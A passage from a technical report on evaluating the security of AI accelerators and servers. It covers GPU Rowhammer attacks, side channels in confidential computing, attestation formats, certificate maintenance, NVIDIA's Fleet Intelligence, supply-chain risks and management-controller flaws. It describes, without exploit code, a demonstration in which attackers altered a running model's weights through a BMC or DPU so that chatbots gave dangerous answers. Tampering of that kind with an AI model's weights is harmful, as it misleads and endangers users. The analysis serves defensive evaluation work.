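| GPUHammer | Breaks an assumption | Programs rely on memory to keep the values they store |
| GPUBreach | Outside the claim | NVIDIA had already advised owners to switch ECC on |
| GPUThor | Breaks the claim | ECC was NVIDIA's recommended defence, and it failed |

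The entry for GPUThor is debatable. NVIDIA recommended ECC but did not guarantee that it would stop Rowhammer, so GPUThor may not have broken a security claim. None of the workstation results contradicts NVIDIA's claims for confidential computing, because the cards tested are older than Hopper, the generation that introduced the feature.

The table omits CENSUS's main finding because it did not involve defeating a protection. The assumption that the TDX module is sound may well be correct, but a customer cannot independently check it.

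### AMD's reply to TDXRay

A vendor can also classify results itself. TDXRay is a set of four techniques that let a host operator trace which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses. The operator does not see the data, but the access pattern can reveal something about it. The researchers demonstrated TDXRay on Intel's technology, and AMD reviewed their paper for any effect on its products.

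In its bulletin *TDXRay* (12 May 2026), AMD describes all the techniques as "already known, documented, and out-of-scope behaviors" and says the paper reveals no new vulnerabilities in AMD products. The bulletin still lists four series of EPYC server processors, and their embedded versions, under "Affected Products". One of them, the 9004 series, includes the processors that Gu and colleagues used to host their H100s. AMD advises software developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data, and to avoid choosing memory addresses based on that data.

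Good arguments support this reply. AMD had published its exclusions before the paper appeared, so it did not add them in response to the findings. Processors share caches and other parts among programs to save time, and hiding every trace of that sharing would make them much slower. Careful programmers can also fix the problem in the software where it matters most. Encryption libraries have used constant-time code for years, and a small library is far easier to change than a processor. If demonstrating a documented exclusion counted as a new vulnerability, vendors would have less reason to document exclusions, and a laboratory could never finish an evaluation.

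But excluding an attack from AMD's threat model doesn't stop an attacker from using it or reduce the data a customer could lose. AMD's advice is also hard to follow for AI software. Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up pieces of the text in a table. The entries it reads depend on the words in the prompt, so the pattern of access could reveal some of those words. A tokeniser could hide the pattern by reading the entire table every time, but with 100,000 entries it would read up to 100,000 times as much data for each lookup. The customer also may not have written the tokeniser, and may have chosen confidential computing because it runs existing software unchanged.

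AMD is right that TDXRay does not break its claim, but customers also need to know how much an operator could learn from the software they run. A laboratory could measure this and publish the result beside the verdict, noting that it did not count towards a pass or fail. AMD could also repeat the exclusion wherever it advertises protection from the host.

### What access to the design adds

In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has made open source. Unlike Gu and colleagues, who had to infer how a closed product works from the traffic around it, they could read the circuit description itself. They used an automated system based on language models to plan and write the tests.

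They concentrated on one module, which receives requests to configure the accelerator and passes them to the right part of it. A request has 50 bits: 16 for an address, 32 for data and two for control. None of these bits identifies the sender or its privileges, so the module can't distinguish an administrator's request from a malicious program's. The researchers also found the line of code that makes the module permanently ready to accept requests.

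The researchers then simulated 31 requests. Thirty of them, 29 writes and one read, reached the part they were addressed to, and the test system flagged each as a violation. The test system could not follow the last request, which went to an unused address. The module had no privilege check, so it was bound to forward every valid request. The 30 violations therefore confirm that the researchers had read the circuit correctly, but they are not 30 separate discoveries.

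Hasan and colleagues identify an assumption that the maker of any chip containing NVDLA needs to verify. They do not claim that an attacker could exploit a finished chip. A chipmaker might put a privilege check in front of the module, which would be a good design.

Because the NVDLA researchers had access to the design, they could run tests that were impossible on the H100. They had a complete list of the module's 17 destinations and could watch requests arrive at each one. On the H100, Gu and colleagues could not tell what the registers that still returned values were for. Nearly all the others returned zero, which could mean either that the firewall had blocked a register or that no register existed at that address. The NVDLA team could also suggest where to add a check, and a chipmaker could add it before manufacturing the chip.

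But a simulated module has no driver, neighbouring memory rows or factory defects. GPUThor depends on how particular memory chips physically behave, so nobody would have found it by reading NVDLA's code. Gu and colleagues also tested the drivers and firmware that customers use, including the old parts that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode.

A vendor can give evaluators the benefits of both methods by cooperating in the review of a finished product. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) examines TDX 1.5, which has 34,862 more lines of firmware code than version 1.0. The reviewers concentrated on the changes, using language models and programs that search code for errors. Intel had already reviewed version 1.0 with Google and version 1.5 with Microsoft, and both reviews found vulnerabilities.

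### Tests a laboratory should repeat

A laboratory can adapt most of these studies for any accelerator it can buy. The table shows what the laboratory can do alone and what it needs the vendor for.

| Subject | Without the vendor | With the vendor's help |
|---|---|---|
| Host access to registers and memory | Read every reachable address with protection off, then on | Learn what each register that still responds is for |
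| Data in transit | Search for planted values, alter headers and queue positions, and time transfers | Read the closed driver code and decrypt a test session |
| Attestation | Submit false reports, and rebuild components that have public source code | Rebuild the remaining firmware from confidential source code |
| Bit flips | Try current Rowhammer attacks on the exact card, with ECC on | Learn the memory layout and count the errors that the memory chips correct internally |
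| Access checks inside the chip | Try only the interfaces that outsiders can reach | Read the circuit design and simulate requests from every source |

The laboratory should start with the tests that need no help from the vendor and run them on every accelerator, because they are cheaper and the vendor can't prevent them. It should repeat the first three tests for each firmware release, and the Rowhammer test whenever the vendor changes its memory supplier, since two cards with the same name can contain different memory chips.

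The most important thing to request from a vendor is the code for the route that carries the weights, such as the CUDA route on the H100, because searching only for planted values could miss a weakly encrypted copy.

Laboratories also have to keep their attacks up to date. An A6000 with ECC on would have passed a test based on GPUHammer in 2025 and failed one based on GPUThor a year later, although the card had not changed. The test report should therefore name the attacks the laboratory tried and their dates, as well as the firmware version.

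## Checking that a running machine matches the evaluated version

A test report is useful only to a buyer who can tell whether their machine runs the version the laboratory tested. A certificate covers one or a few versions, but data centres change constantly as vendors release firmware, technicians swap failed cards and operators upgrade drivers, often one rack at a time. After a year, a thousand servers that were identical on delivery could be running several combinations of firmware and software, and a laboratory may not have tested any of those combinations.

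Attestation compares a machine's firmware with the vendor's list of released firmware. Certification bodies keep a separate list of evaluated versions, and the buyer has to match the two lists.

### From measurement to decision

Attestation begins with measurements, which are hashes of a device's code and settings. A virtual machine under Intel's TDX has four registers that accumulate measurements. To record a measurement m, the processor replaces the register's old value R with SHA-384(R ‖ m), the hash of the two joined together. Software can add measurements to a register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own loading.

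The device then signs the measurements together with a nonce, a random number that the customer has just generated. Without the nonce, an operator could save a report from a clean machine and send it again after altering the machine.

A verifier, which is a program or an online service, then checks the signature, the digital certificates behind it and the nonce. Next it compares the measurements with the vendor's reference values. NVIDIA puts these values in files called reference integrity manifests, which it generates when it builds a GPU's firmware. The verifier needs them because a security fix and a malicious alteration both change a fingerprint into an unrelated number, so the fingerprint alone doesn't show what has changed.

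Finally, the customer accepts or refuses the machine under a policy, which can require an exact version or a minimum one. For example, Intel gives its TDX module a security version number, so a customer can accept that number or anything higher. Customers who want the certified version need an exact match. Once the first security patch comes out after the evaluation, they have to choose between that version and a minimum version that includes every known fix.

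All of this assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did from an Intel processor. The check also depends on the vendor's reference values, even when another company does the comparison. Intel's attestation service can check NVIDIA GPUs with a local verifier instead of NVIDIA's online service, but it still gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

### A TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU

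A customer who sends model weights to a protected virtual machine with a GPU has to check both the host processor and the GPU. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for the combined result. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA wrote the format for Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires on 20 January 2027 unless they replace it.

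The verifier appraises three parts separately and gives each a status, then gives an overall status. The draft includes a sample result in which all four statuses are "affirming", the favourable grade, although the details are less reassuring.

| Part | What the verifier reports | Awkward details in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| TDX | Fingerprints of Intel's TDX module and the virtual machine's initial contents, security version numbers, and whether debugging is on | The platform's status is "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories listed as reasons |
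| Guest, the software inside the virtual machine | Secure boot, debuggers, and a key for delivering secrets | Enforcement of code signing is off |
| GPU | Signature, nonce, manifests, and which measurements match | Two groups of measurements, for the chip's fuses and some of its firmware, have no reference value |

The sample shows that a verifier could give an overall pass to a machine with known flaws, and a customer who read only the overall status would not find out. The sample is probably a mock-up, because its GPU model field decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, while its measurements refer to GB100, a Blackwell chip, so it isn't evidence that Azure accepts outdated machines. The rule for the overall status is also unsettled, though a note in the draft gives the current preference as the lowest status of any part.

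The customer also needs to know that the three parts belong to the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could combine a genuine TDX report from one server with a genuine GPU report from another. The format has an optional field for this, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". A careful policy would require "true". If the machine meets the policy, the customer encrypts the secrets with the key in the guest's part of the result.

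Kostal and colleagues assume that the hardware doesn't change after the check. The sample result is valid for eight hours but reflects the machine only at the moment it supplied the evidence, so the operator's platform must prevent anyone from plugging in another GPU during those hours. They also assume that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. A model split across eight GPUs that constantly exchange data doesn't meet this assumption, even though one result can list several GPUs.

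### Where a certificate number could go

The draft has no field for a Common Criteria or FIPS 140-3 certificate number, but such a number could be linked to a reference value in three places. The certificates the draft mentions are digital files used to authenticate keys.

The most direct way to match a running machine to the evaluated version is through the manifest. The GPU's part of the verifier's result identifies each manifest the verifier used, such as the one for the card's firmware. NIST could publish a signed statement that the H100's certificate 5446 covers the firmware in a particular manifest, and a verifier could look up that statement.

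The second is the appraisal policy, which also has an identifier. A verifier could write a policy that accepts only the versions on one certificate and name the policy after that certificate. Customers would see the name in the result, but would have to trust that the verifier copied the versions correctly.

The third is a new field among the claims that the verifier itself adds. The guest's part of the result already has a similar Microsoft field, which records whether the virtual machine meets Azure's own compliance baseline. The new field could hold a certificate's number and, because certificates expire, its current status.

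Someone would still have to establish which fingerprints belong to the evaluated version, because certificates usually identify firmware by version number, while a GPU reports fingerprints. The laboratory is best placed to do this because it has the evaluated machine. It could request an attestation report from that machine and publish the fingerprints with the certificate, which would take almost no extra work. The short reports in the S.A.F.E. programme already identify firmware by fingerprint.

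Even a perfect link between the running machine and the evaluated version would leave part of the evaluated configuration unchecked. A verifier can confirm that debugging is off, but cannot confirm by any measurement that only trustworthy staff enter the server room.

### How many versions have to agree

For confidential mode on a single H100, NVIDIA's August 2025 release specifies the GPU firmware, the host kernel, the guest operating system, the verifier, and the driver and CUDA versions. The kernel differs between Intel and AMD hosts, and the firmware differs among the H100, H20 and H800, which are all Hopper GPUs. Blackwell needs verifier version 2.6.0 instead of 2.5.0.

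NVIDIA's compatibility matrix matches firmware, drivers and confidential modes, and gives a status for each firmware's manifest. The company's template for a validated configuration goes much further, with nine layers:

- server platform
- host processor's protections
- GPU's confidential mode
- host software that runs virtual machines
- guest image
- NVIDIA driver
- key release
- network and storage
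- scope of the validation tests

If a fleet had only two variants of each of the first eight layers, 256 (2^8) combinations would be possible, and a certificate for one would not cover the other 255.

The template is looser than a certificate. Its worked example, a server with AMD processors, specifies driver "580+" and AMD security firmware "1.55+", so it allows later versions that nobody had tested when NVIDIA wrote it. The last layer allows both positive and negative tests, but the example lists only positive ones: the virtual machine boots, attestation succeeds, the key service releases a test key and the model answers requests. A key service that released keys to every machine would pass all four. An evaluator should also test at least one altered machine and confirm that the service does not release a key to it.

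### One update, step by step

Suppose an H100 server has a certificate for firmware bundle 1.7.1. A researcher finds a flaw that lets host software read GPU memory, and NVIDIA fixes it in version 1.8.0. The version numbers are real, but the certificate and the flaw are invented.

The operator has 1,000 such servers, and a customer's key service accepts only the fingerprints of version 1.7.1. When the operator updates the first server to 1.8.0, its fingerprints change. NVIDIA's verifier finds the new fingerprints in the manifest for 1.8.0 and passes the server, but the customer's key service rejects it, so the server can't decrypt the model. To prevent this, the customer has to add the new fingerprints to the key service before the update starts.

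If the operator updates 50 servers a day, the work takes 20 days, and the key service must accept both versions during that time. An attacker who controls one host could keep it on 1.7.1, pass attestation and use the flaw to steal the weights. Once every server is updated, the customer can remove 1.7.1 from the policy. The servers then run a version that doesn't have the known flaw but isn't the one that was evaluated.

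The operator can't easily reverse this, because NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier in its confidential modes. NVIDIA's August 2025 release requires at least 1.8.0 for confidential mode on the H100, so an operator who stayed on 1.7.1, the certified version, would have to use older drivers. NVIDIA could also put the manifest for 1.7.1 on hold, and a strict verifier would then reject that version.

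### Stay, patch or extend the certificate

| Choice | The flaw | The certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the evaluated version | Remains open | Still applies, but the laboratory did not know about the flaw |
| Install the fix immediately | Closed | Does not cover the new version |
| Ask for maintenance or a new evaluation | Open until the operator installs the fix | Covers the new version after approval |
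| Use a patching procedure that was part of the evaluation | Closed quickly | The certification body updates it afterwards if necessary |

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement has rules, called assurance continuity, for changes to certified products. The vendor sends the certification body an analysis of what changed and how the change affects the evaluated security functions. If the certification body considers the effect minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's public record, a process called maintenance. If the effect is major, a laboratory has to evaluate the new version, though it can reuse earlier results. Maintenance doesn't include a fresh vulnerability analysis, so a maintained certificate doesn't show whether the product resists attacks discovered since the original evaluation.

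A requirement such as ALC_FLR.1, which NVIDIA's vehicle hypervisor met, covers the vendor's procedure for fixing flaws but not the future fixes themselves.

The EUCC, the EU's scheme, has a better answer to urgent flaws. A vendor can have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product, and the rules then depend on the patch:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluated product, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays the same.
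- If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body issues an updated certificate.
- If it fixes a confirmed flaw with critical effects, the vendor can release it at once while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

The vendor has five working days to report or submit the patch. The imaginary H100 flaw would probably count as critical, so the operator could install 1.8.0 without waiting. But this works only if the vendor submitted its patching procedure as part of the original evaluation.

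FIPS 140-3 is stricter about versions. Each certificate lists the exact hardware and firmware versions it covers, and any other version is unvalidated until NIST's programme adds it. Changes that don't affect security need only a light review, and fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities have a shorter process. Larger changes require new tests or a full validation. A US agency that must use validated modules could therefore break the rules by installing a fix before the certificate covers it.

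How quickly updates are approved matters more than what the approval procedure is called. If a vendor releases firmware every T days and approval takes A days, the latest version is certified for (T − A)/T of the time. With a release every 91 days and a 30-day approval, that is about two thirds of the time. If approval takes 100 days, the latest version is never certified.

Most customers should install the fix for a flaw that lets the host read weights, because the attack is public and the certificate doesn't protect against it. The earlier tests are still useful evidence about the code that didn't change. A customer who rents a single GPU, for example, could reasonably wait if the flaw affects only the eight-GPU mode. Fixes can also be faulty, as NCC Group found when it checked Caliptra's. An independent review of just the changes, like the ones S.A.F.E. offers, would give the customer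 some evidence about the new version long before a full evaluation could.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI computing to run its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA says the software "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products", according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. The results are meant for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery.

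An operator installs a software agent on each server to collect data about the machine and request signed measurements from the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service compares these measurements with the manifests and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. NVIDIA says that a pass shows the GPU has a "known-good configuration that is untampered with and up to date". That claim is about released firmware, which may not have been evaluated, so a pass doesn't show that the GPU is running an evaluated version.

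The identity check has large gaps. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a guide to setting up the agent, states that attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential mode. Hopper GPUs can run the agent but cannot be attested, and a customer who turns on confidential mode to protect weights from the cloud provider loses attestation for that GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs moving through regional trade routes. Fleet Intelligence could not have attested any of these GPUs because they are all older than Blackwell.

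The evidence for location is weaker. NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging* explains that servers belong to "compute zones", each with a location, and that customers may use these groups as they choose. In NVIDIA's instructions for enrolling a server, the compute zone is an optional label that the operator types in, so an operator who wanted to hide a smuggled GPU could enter a false one.

NVIDIA has also worked on a method that is harder to fool. *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* (Republic World, December 2025) reports that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a GPU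 in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply in 10 milliseconds would rule Shenzhen out.

A slow reply to a location check would prove little about where a GPU is, because an operator can add delay. The GPU also has to sign the reply, or a computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU located elsewhere. Signing takes time, and each millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty to the estimated distance. An NVIDIA official compared the precision to other internet-based location services, which may be enough to identify a country but not a building.

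The audits' method is unclear. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor details of how it would verify location. It also points out that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, since a company can rent computing power from another country.

Fleet Intelligence could still help a buyer match a fleet to a certificate. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, inventory reports can include firmware and driver versions, and the service checks servers against NVIDIA's database of known vulnerabilities. An auditor could compare the versions with those on the certificate. NVIDIA can also sign the reports, which shows that nobody altered them after the service produced them. But the driver version and the compute zone come from software on the operator's host, so a dishonest operator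 could falsify them before NVIDIA signs the report.

When NVIDIA introduced the service in December 2025, it said that the service was optional and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The new requirement doesn't contradict the statement about hardware, because operators install the agent as software. But in August 2025 the company's chief security officer had defended software features of this kind as optional and under the user's control, and Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these cloud companies.

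NVIDIA has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, so outsiders can check what it collects, but the service that decides whether a GPU passes runs in NVIDIA's cloud. No independent evaluation of Fleet Intelligence appears to have been published by early December 2026. A laboratory could start with a simple test of the location claim by enrolling a server in one country under a compute zone in another and checking whether the service raises an alarm.

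## Supply chain and management firmware outside the evaluated scope

Attestation can confirm that an accelerator is running the evaluated firmware, but it relies on a secret that a factory put into the chip and covers few of the surrounding parts. Many companies handle an accelerator before it reaches a data centre. NVIDIA, for example, designs its GPUs, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and other suppliers make the memory and assemble the servers. Any of these companies could alter the product, as could an intruder in their networks or someone with access to a shipment.

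### From design to installation

A chip designer buys some circuits as finished blocks, such as the Rambus encryption circuits. A factory etches the complete design onto silicon, and a packaging plant mounts each chip beside its memory. Equipment then loads the secret that gives the chip its identity. Assemblers fit the chip to a board and the board into a server, a carrier ships the server, and technicians install it.

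| Stage | One possible alteration | Evidence available | Does a product certificate normally examine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in design blocks | The supplier hides a function that switches off a memory check | Review of the design, or a separate certificate for the block | Yes, if the block is inside the boundary and evaluators can read its design |
| Fabrication | Someone at the factory changes the circuit pattern | Factory audit, and comparison of sample chips with the design | Only if the evaluation includes the factory |
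| Packaging | Someone adds a small chip that records signals | Plant audit, and X-rays of samples | Only if the evaluation includes the plant |
| Key insertion | An employee copies the chips' secrets | Audit of the equipment and its logs | Only if the evaluation includes the site |
| Board assembly | Someone fits a storage chip that holds altered firmware | Component inventory, photographs and firmware fingerprints | Rarely, if the certified product is only the accelerator |
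| Shipping | A thief swaps the card for a counterfeit | Numbered seals and a device identity certificate | The vendor's delivery procedure, but not the individual shipment |
| Installation | A technician leaves a debug port open | Acceptance tests and attestation | Only the instructions for installing the product |

For the later stages, evaluators mostly check the vendor's procedures for delivery and site security. They may visit the sites, but they don't track individual shipments to customers.

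The sites that evaluators visit depend on the product. The evaluation of NVIDIA's vehicle hypervisor included three NVIDIA sites, none of them a chip factory, because the product was software. Evaluators of smart-card chips normally audit the factories, and an accelerator evaluation could require the same.

Theft of the secrets during key insertion would be especially hard to detect. Inspection would find nothing wrong because every chip would match its design, yet the thief could forge attestation reports from any of them. A designer can reduce this risk by having each chip generate its own secret, so that the factory receives only the matching public key.

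Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Attestation would expose a fake accelerator that lacks a genuine key, but only if the buyer runs the check and the accelerator model supports it.

### Why a sample cannot vouch for every unit

A laboratory tests a few units, usually supplied by the vendor, and the certificate covers every unit of that version. This is reasonable for firmware, because two files with the same cryptographic hash are almost certainly identical, but no equivalent check covers every transistor in a chip.

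Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 accelerators and someone has altered 10 of them. If the buyer picks 20 at random and takes them apart, the chance that all 20 are unaltered is about (1 − 10/10,000)^20, or 98%. The buyer would have to inspect about 2,600 for a 95% chance of including at least one altered unit. A close inspection of the circuits destroys the chip, so at $30,000 each the buyer would destroy $78 million of hardware.

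That calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every alteration they see. If they recognise only half, they need to inspect about 5,200 units. If their method can't detect that kind of alteration, even taking apart all 10,000 would not reveal it.

Sampling detects widespread faults much better than rare ones. If 10% of the chips were faulty, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 88% of the time. But a deliberate attacker has good reason to alter as few chips as possible, perhaps only those addressed to one customer. The units a vendor sends to a laboratory ship separately from that customer's order, so a buyer who fears a targeted attack should take samples from its own delivery.

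Inspectors also lack a reliable way to compare a finished chip with its design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper on how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips, lists this as an open research problem. It also describes untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for any check built into the chip itself. One alternative it discusses is a separate device, vetted by both sides, that intercepts data passing between accelerators. Owners could add some versions to existing servers, and the check would then depend less on the chip's maker. But much of the technology for such checks is still unbuilt or untested.

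### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Site audit | A factory had sound controls when the auditors visited | Staff may behave differently later, and the audit may leave out subcontractors |
| Tamper-evident delivery | Nobody opened the box after the sender sealed it | A skilled thief may copy the seal, and an intact seal is no evidence about earlier stages |
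| Device identity certificate | The device holds a key that the vendor certified | A copied key also passes, and a genuine chip can sit on an altered board |
| Component inventory | Which parts and firmware versions the server should contain | The list may be wrong, and a listed part may be fake or flawed |
| Physical inspection of samples | Some parts are missing, added or substituted | The result covers only the units inspected, and the deepest inspections destroy them |

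A buyer with a limited budget should probably start with identity certificates, because software can check every accelerator at almost no cost. Seals are also cheap, but someone has to compare their numbers with a list sent separately from the shipment. Physical inspection makes most sense for buyers who expect a government or another well-funded attacker to target them specifically.

Inventories are most useful after installation. When a researcher discloses a flaw in one supplier's firmware, the owner can look up which servers contain that firmware, even if they carry different brand names. Eclypsium, a US company that sells such inventories, asks customers whether they can prove their AI hardware is "authentic, current, and free of compromise". An inventory is good evidence that firmware is current, but much weaker evidence that it is authentic or free of compromise.

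### Weaknesses in management controllers

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is probably the most important component to check besides the accelerator, because it can control the whole host. A certificate that covers only the accelerator would normally leave out the BMC.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. They developed nine working exploits without the source code. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in. From the BMC, the team took control of the host's operating system without any of its passwords, and confirmed that an attacker could also switch off the host's secure boot. The attack was not difficult because the firmware lacked several standard defences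 against memory errors.

AMI fixed the flaws, and NVIDIA published its own notices at the same time so that its customers could act sooner. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in showing that it tests its suppliers, since its DGX H100 servers depend on BMCs. But the findings are more credible because they were also awkward for NVIDIA, whose customers were among those affected.

The team attacked the host and did not attack the GPU's own barrier against the BMC, so the research does not show that a BMC can read weights inside an H100 in confidential mode. If that mode is off, an attacker who controls the host could read the weights.

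In August 2026, HD Moore of the security company runZero disclosed 123 more vulnerabilities in BMCs from eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. Network World reports that attackers could already enter about 12% of BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password, and that these flaws raised the share to about a third. These figures come from runZero's own customers, so other companies' networks could be better or worse. One of the flaws came from an earlier fix. Supermicro had added a built-in password to stop BMCs from leaking password data, and attackers could use that password to get in.

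A server's factory password is a weakness that the buyer inherits. Help Net Security reports that Supermicro prints a unique password of ten capital letters on a sticker on each chassis. Anyone who handles the server before installation could read it. An attacker with leaked password data could instead use eight GPUs to try all 141 trillion combinations in about an hour. The buyer should therefore replace the password at installation.

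Altered BMC firmware can also remain on a server after the operator tries to clean it. Binarly, which sells firmware security software, found two flaws in Supermicro BMCs that let attackers install malicious firmware that is hard to remove. It warns that such firmware can survive the usual preparation of a server for its next user. Wiping the disks would therefore not remove firmware altered during shipping.

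A server that was sound when the buyer received it can still get malicious firmware through a later update. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, by aggregoctt, describes a flaw that remained after an incomplete fix for one NVIDIA had discovered. An attacker who took over the update server could replace the genuine files, and an affected BMC would accept the replacements.

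### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of what such a compromise could do to an AI model. The attack remotely changed a model's weights while it was in use. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that one model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than before, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium says the attack took less than a minute and gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

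An attacker generally needs access to a network that reaches the baseboard management controller (BMC) or a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that helps run the data centre. Some security settings also have to be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change the machine's memory.

NVIDIA replied that strong protections on memory access can block the attack, and that the "hypothetical scenarios" revealed nothing new to the industry. Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the method was fundamentally the same as earlier attacks through direct access to memory. The demonstration's main contribution is therefore to show how such an attack affects a model's answers. Scripps News does not name the settings that had to be off, so its readers can't judge how many data centres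 are exposed.

Eclypsium and NVIDIA both had products to sell. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own announcement, says NVIDIA "partnered with" the company on the work. Eclypsium sells monitoring for AI data centres and had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups the previous December (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA had announced a new security platform a month before the demonstration. These interests are a reason to want an outside laboratory to repeat the results, though they don't make the results false.

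If someone changes a model's weights in the host's memory before they reach the GPU, the GPU will do the arithmetic correctly with the wrong numbers. Its attestation report will look normal because the report covers the GPU's firmware and settings, not the model. The owner could compare the weights' fingerprint with a trusted copy when the model loads, but that would miss any change made after the check.

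Ordinary quality tests might miss altered weights. Osborne cites a University of Toronto experiment in which one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which any owner would soon notice. Errors confined to one subject would be much harder to detect. Buyers who rely on a model's answers therefore need a claim that nobody can alter the weights, as well as one that nobody can read them.

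### A separate certificate for management firmware

A component excluded from one evaluation can be evaluated separately. In February 2023 the Chinese server maker xFusion obtained a Common Criteria certificate for its BMC firmware, iBMC 3.3.10.7, at EAL4 with ALC_FLR.1, the same level as NVIDIA's hypervisor. xFusion sponsored the evaluation, and the laboratory UL carried it out in Leiden.

The claim covers many of the functions that fail in other BMCs, including logins, permissions, encrypted connections, secure boot and updates. The evaluated firmware also checks the host's start-up firmware. *Certification Report xFusion Server intelligent Baseboard Management Controller iBMC version 3.3.10.7* (Kvassnes, 2023) reports that the evaluators spent 30 days testing and found no vulnerability that an attacker of Enhanced-Basic potential could exploit. This is much better evidence than a vendor's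 assurance, especially since the flaws NVIDIA found in AMI's firmware were in similar functions.

The evaluation boundary contains only the firmware. The certificate lists 26 server models that can run it, but the evaluators tested it on only one, the FusionServer 2288H V6, an ordinary rack server. The list also includes the G5500 V7, which xFusion builds for GPUs. The firmware might behave differently on that model if its board connects the BMC to other devices. The evaluators spent all 30 days on logical tests, so the result provides no evidence about physical attacks.

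The security target, xFusion (2023), lists eight assumptions, including physical protection, trustworthy staff, a separate management network and a sound hardware root of trust. An owner who connected the BMC directly to the public internet would break the network assumption, and the certificate would then be of little use in judging that owner's risk. Kvassnes nevertheless writes that the evaluation revealed no threats that the product's own functions fail to counter. That statement fits poorly with eight assumptions about the product's surroundings, and it was also out of place in NVIDIA's certification report.

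xFusion announced the result under the headline "xFusion Server Receives World's First CC EAL4+ Security Certification". Kvassnes states that the server itself is outside the evaluated scope. A buyer who read only the headline could easily conclude that the laboratory had tested the whole machine.

The certificate also ended early. An older sec-certs record gives an expiry date of 28 February 2028, but sec-certs' *xFusion Server intelligent Baseboard Management Controller iBMC version 3.3.10.7* lists the certificate as archived, with validity ending on 3 April 2026. A certificate for Huawei's similarly named firmware ended a week earlier, according to sec-certs. The records don't include a reason. TrustCB says the Dutch scheme behind both certificates is closed except for maintenance, but active certificates continue, so the closure alone may not explain why they ended. Buyers should check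 a certificate's current status rather than rely on its printed expiry date.

### Why two certificates do not make a secure server

Suppose a cloud provider installs an accelerator in a server that runs xFusion's certified firmware. The accelerator has a hypothetical certificate confirming that host software can't read a model's weights. Both certificates could be accurate and the server could still be insecure.

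The two evaluations assume different attackers. The xFusion BMC evaluation assumes that administrators are trustworthy, and its evaluators confirmed that the BMC keeps unauthorised people out. An accelerator customer who distrusts the cloud provider wants protection from those same administrators.

The connection between the products may also go untested. An administrator might use the BMC to reset the accelerator while it is wiping one tenant's data. The BMC's evaluators would see a legitimate command from an authorised user. The accelerator's evaluators might have tested resets from the host but not from the BMC. The next tenant could then find part of the previous tenant's model in memory, even though each product had passed its own tests.

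Neither certificate in this example covers the DPU, which was one of the routes to the model in Eclypsium's demonstration. The host processor and the permanent start-up code would also need separate evidence.

A composite evaluation can examine the connections between different suppliers' components, or one evaluation can cover the whole platform, as under NIAP's profile for computing platforms. Evaluating the whole platform removes some of the gaps between suppliers, but the profile assumes that administrators are trustworthy, so it doesn't address the cloud customer's main question of whether they are protected from the provider's own administrators.

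A laboratory could test that question on the assembled server. It would give testers full administrator rights on the BMC and the DPU, hide a secret value among the weights on the accelerator, and ask them to read or change it. If they succeeded, the server would fail the test, even if all its components were certified.

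## Security of the data centre and its staff

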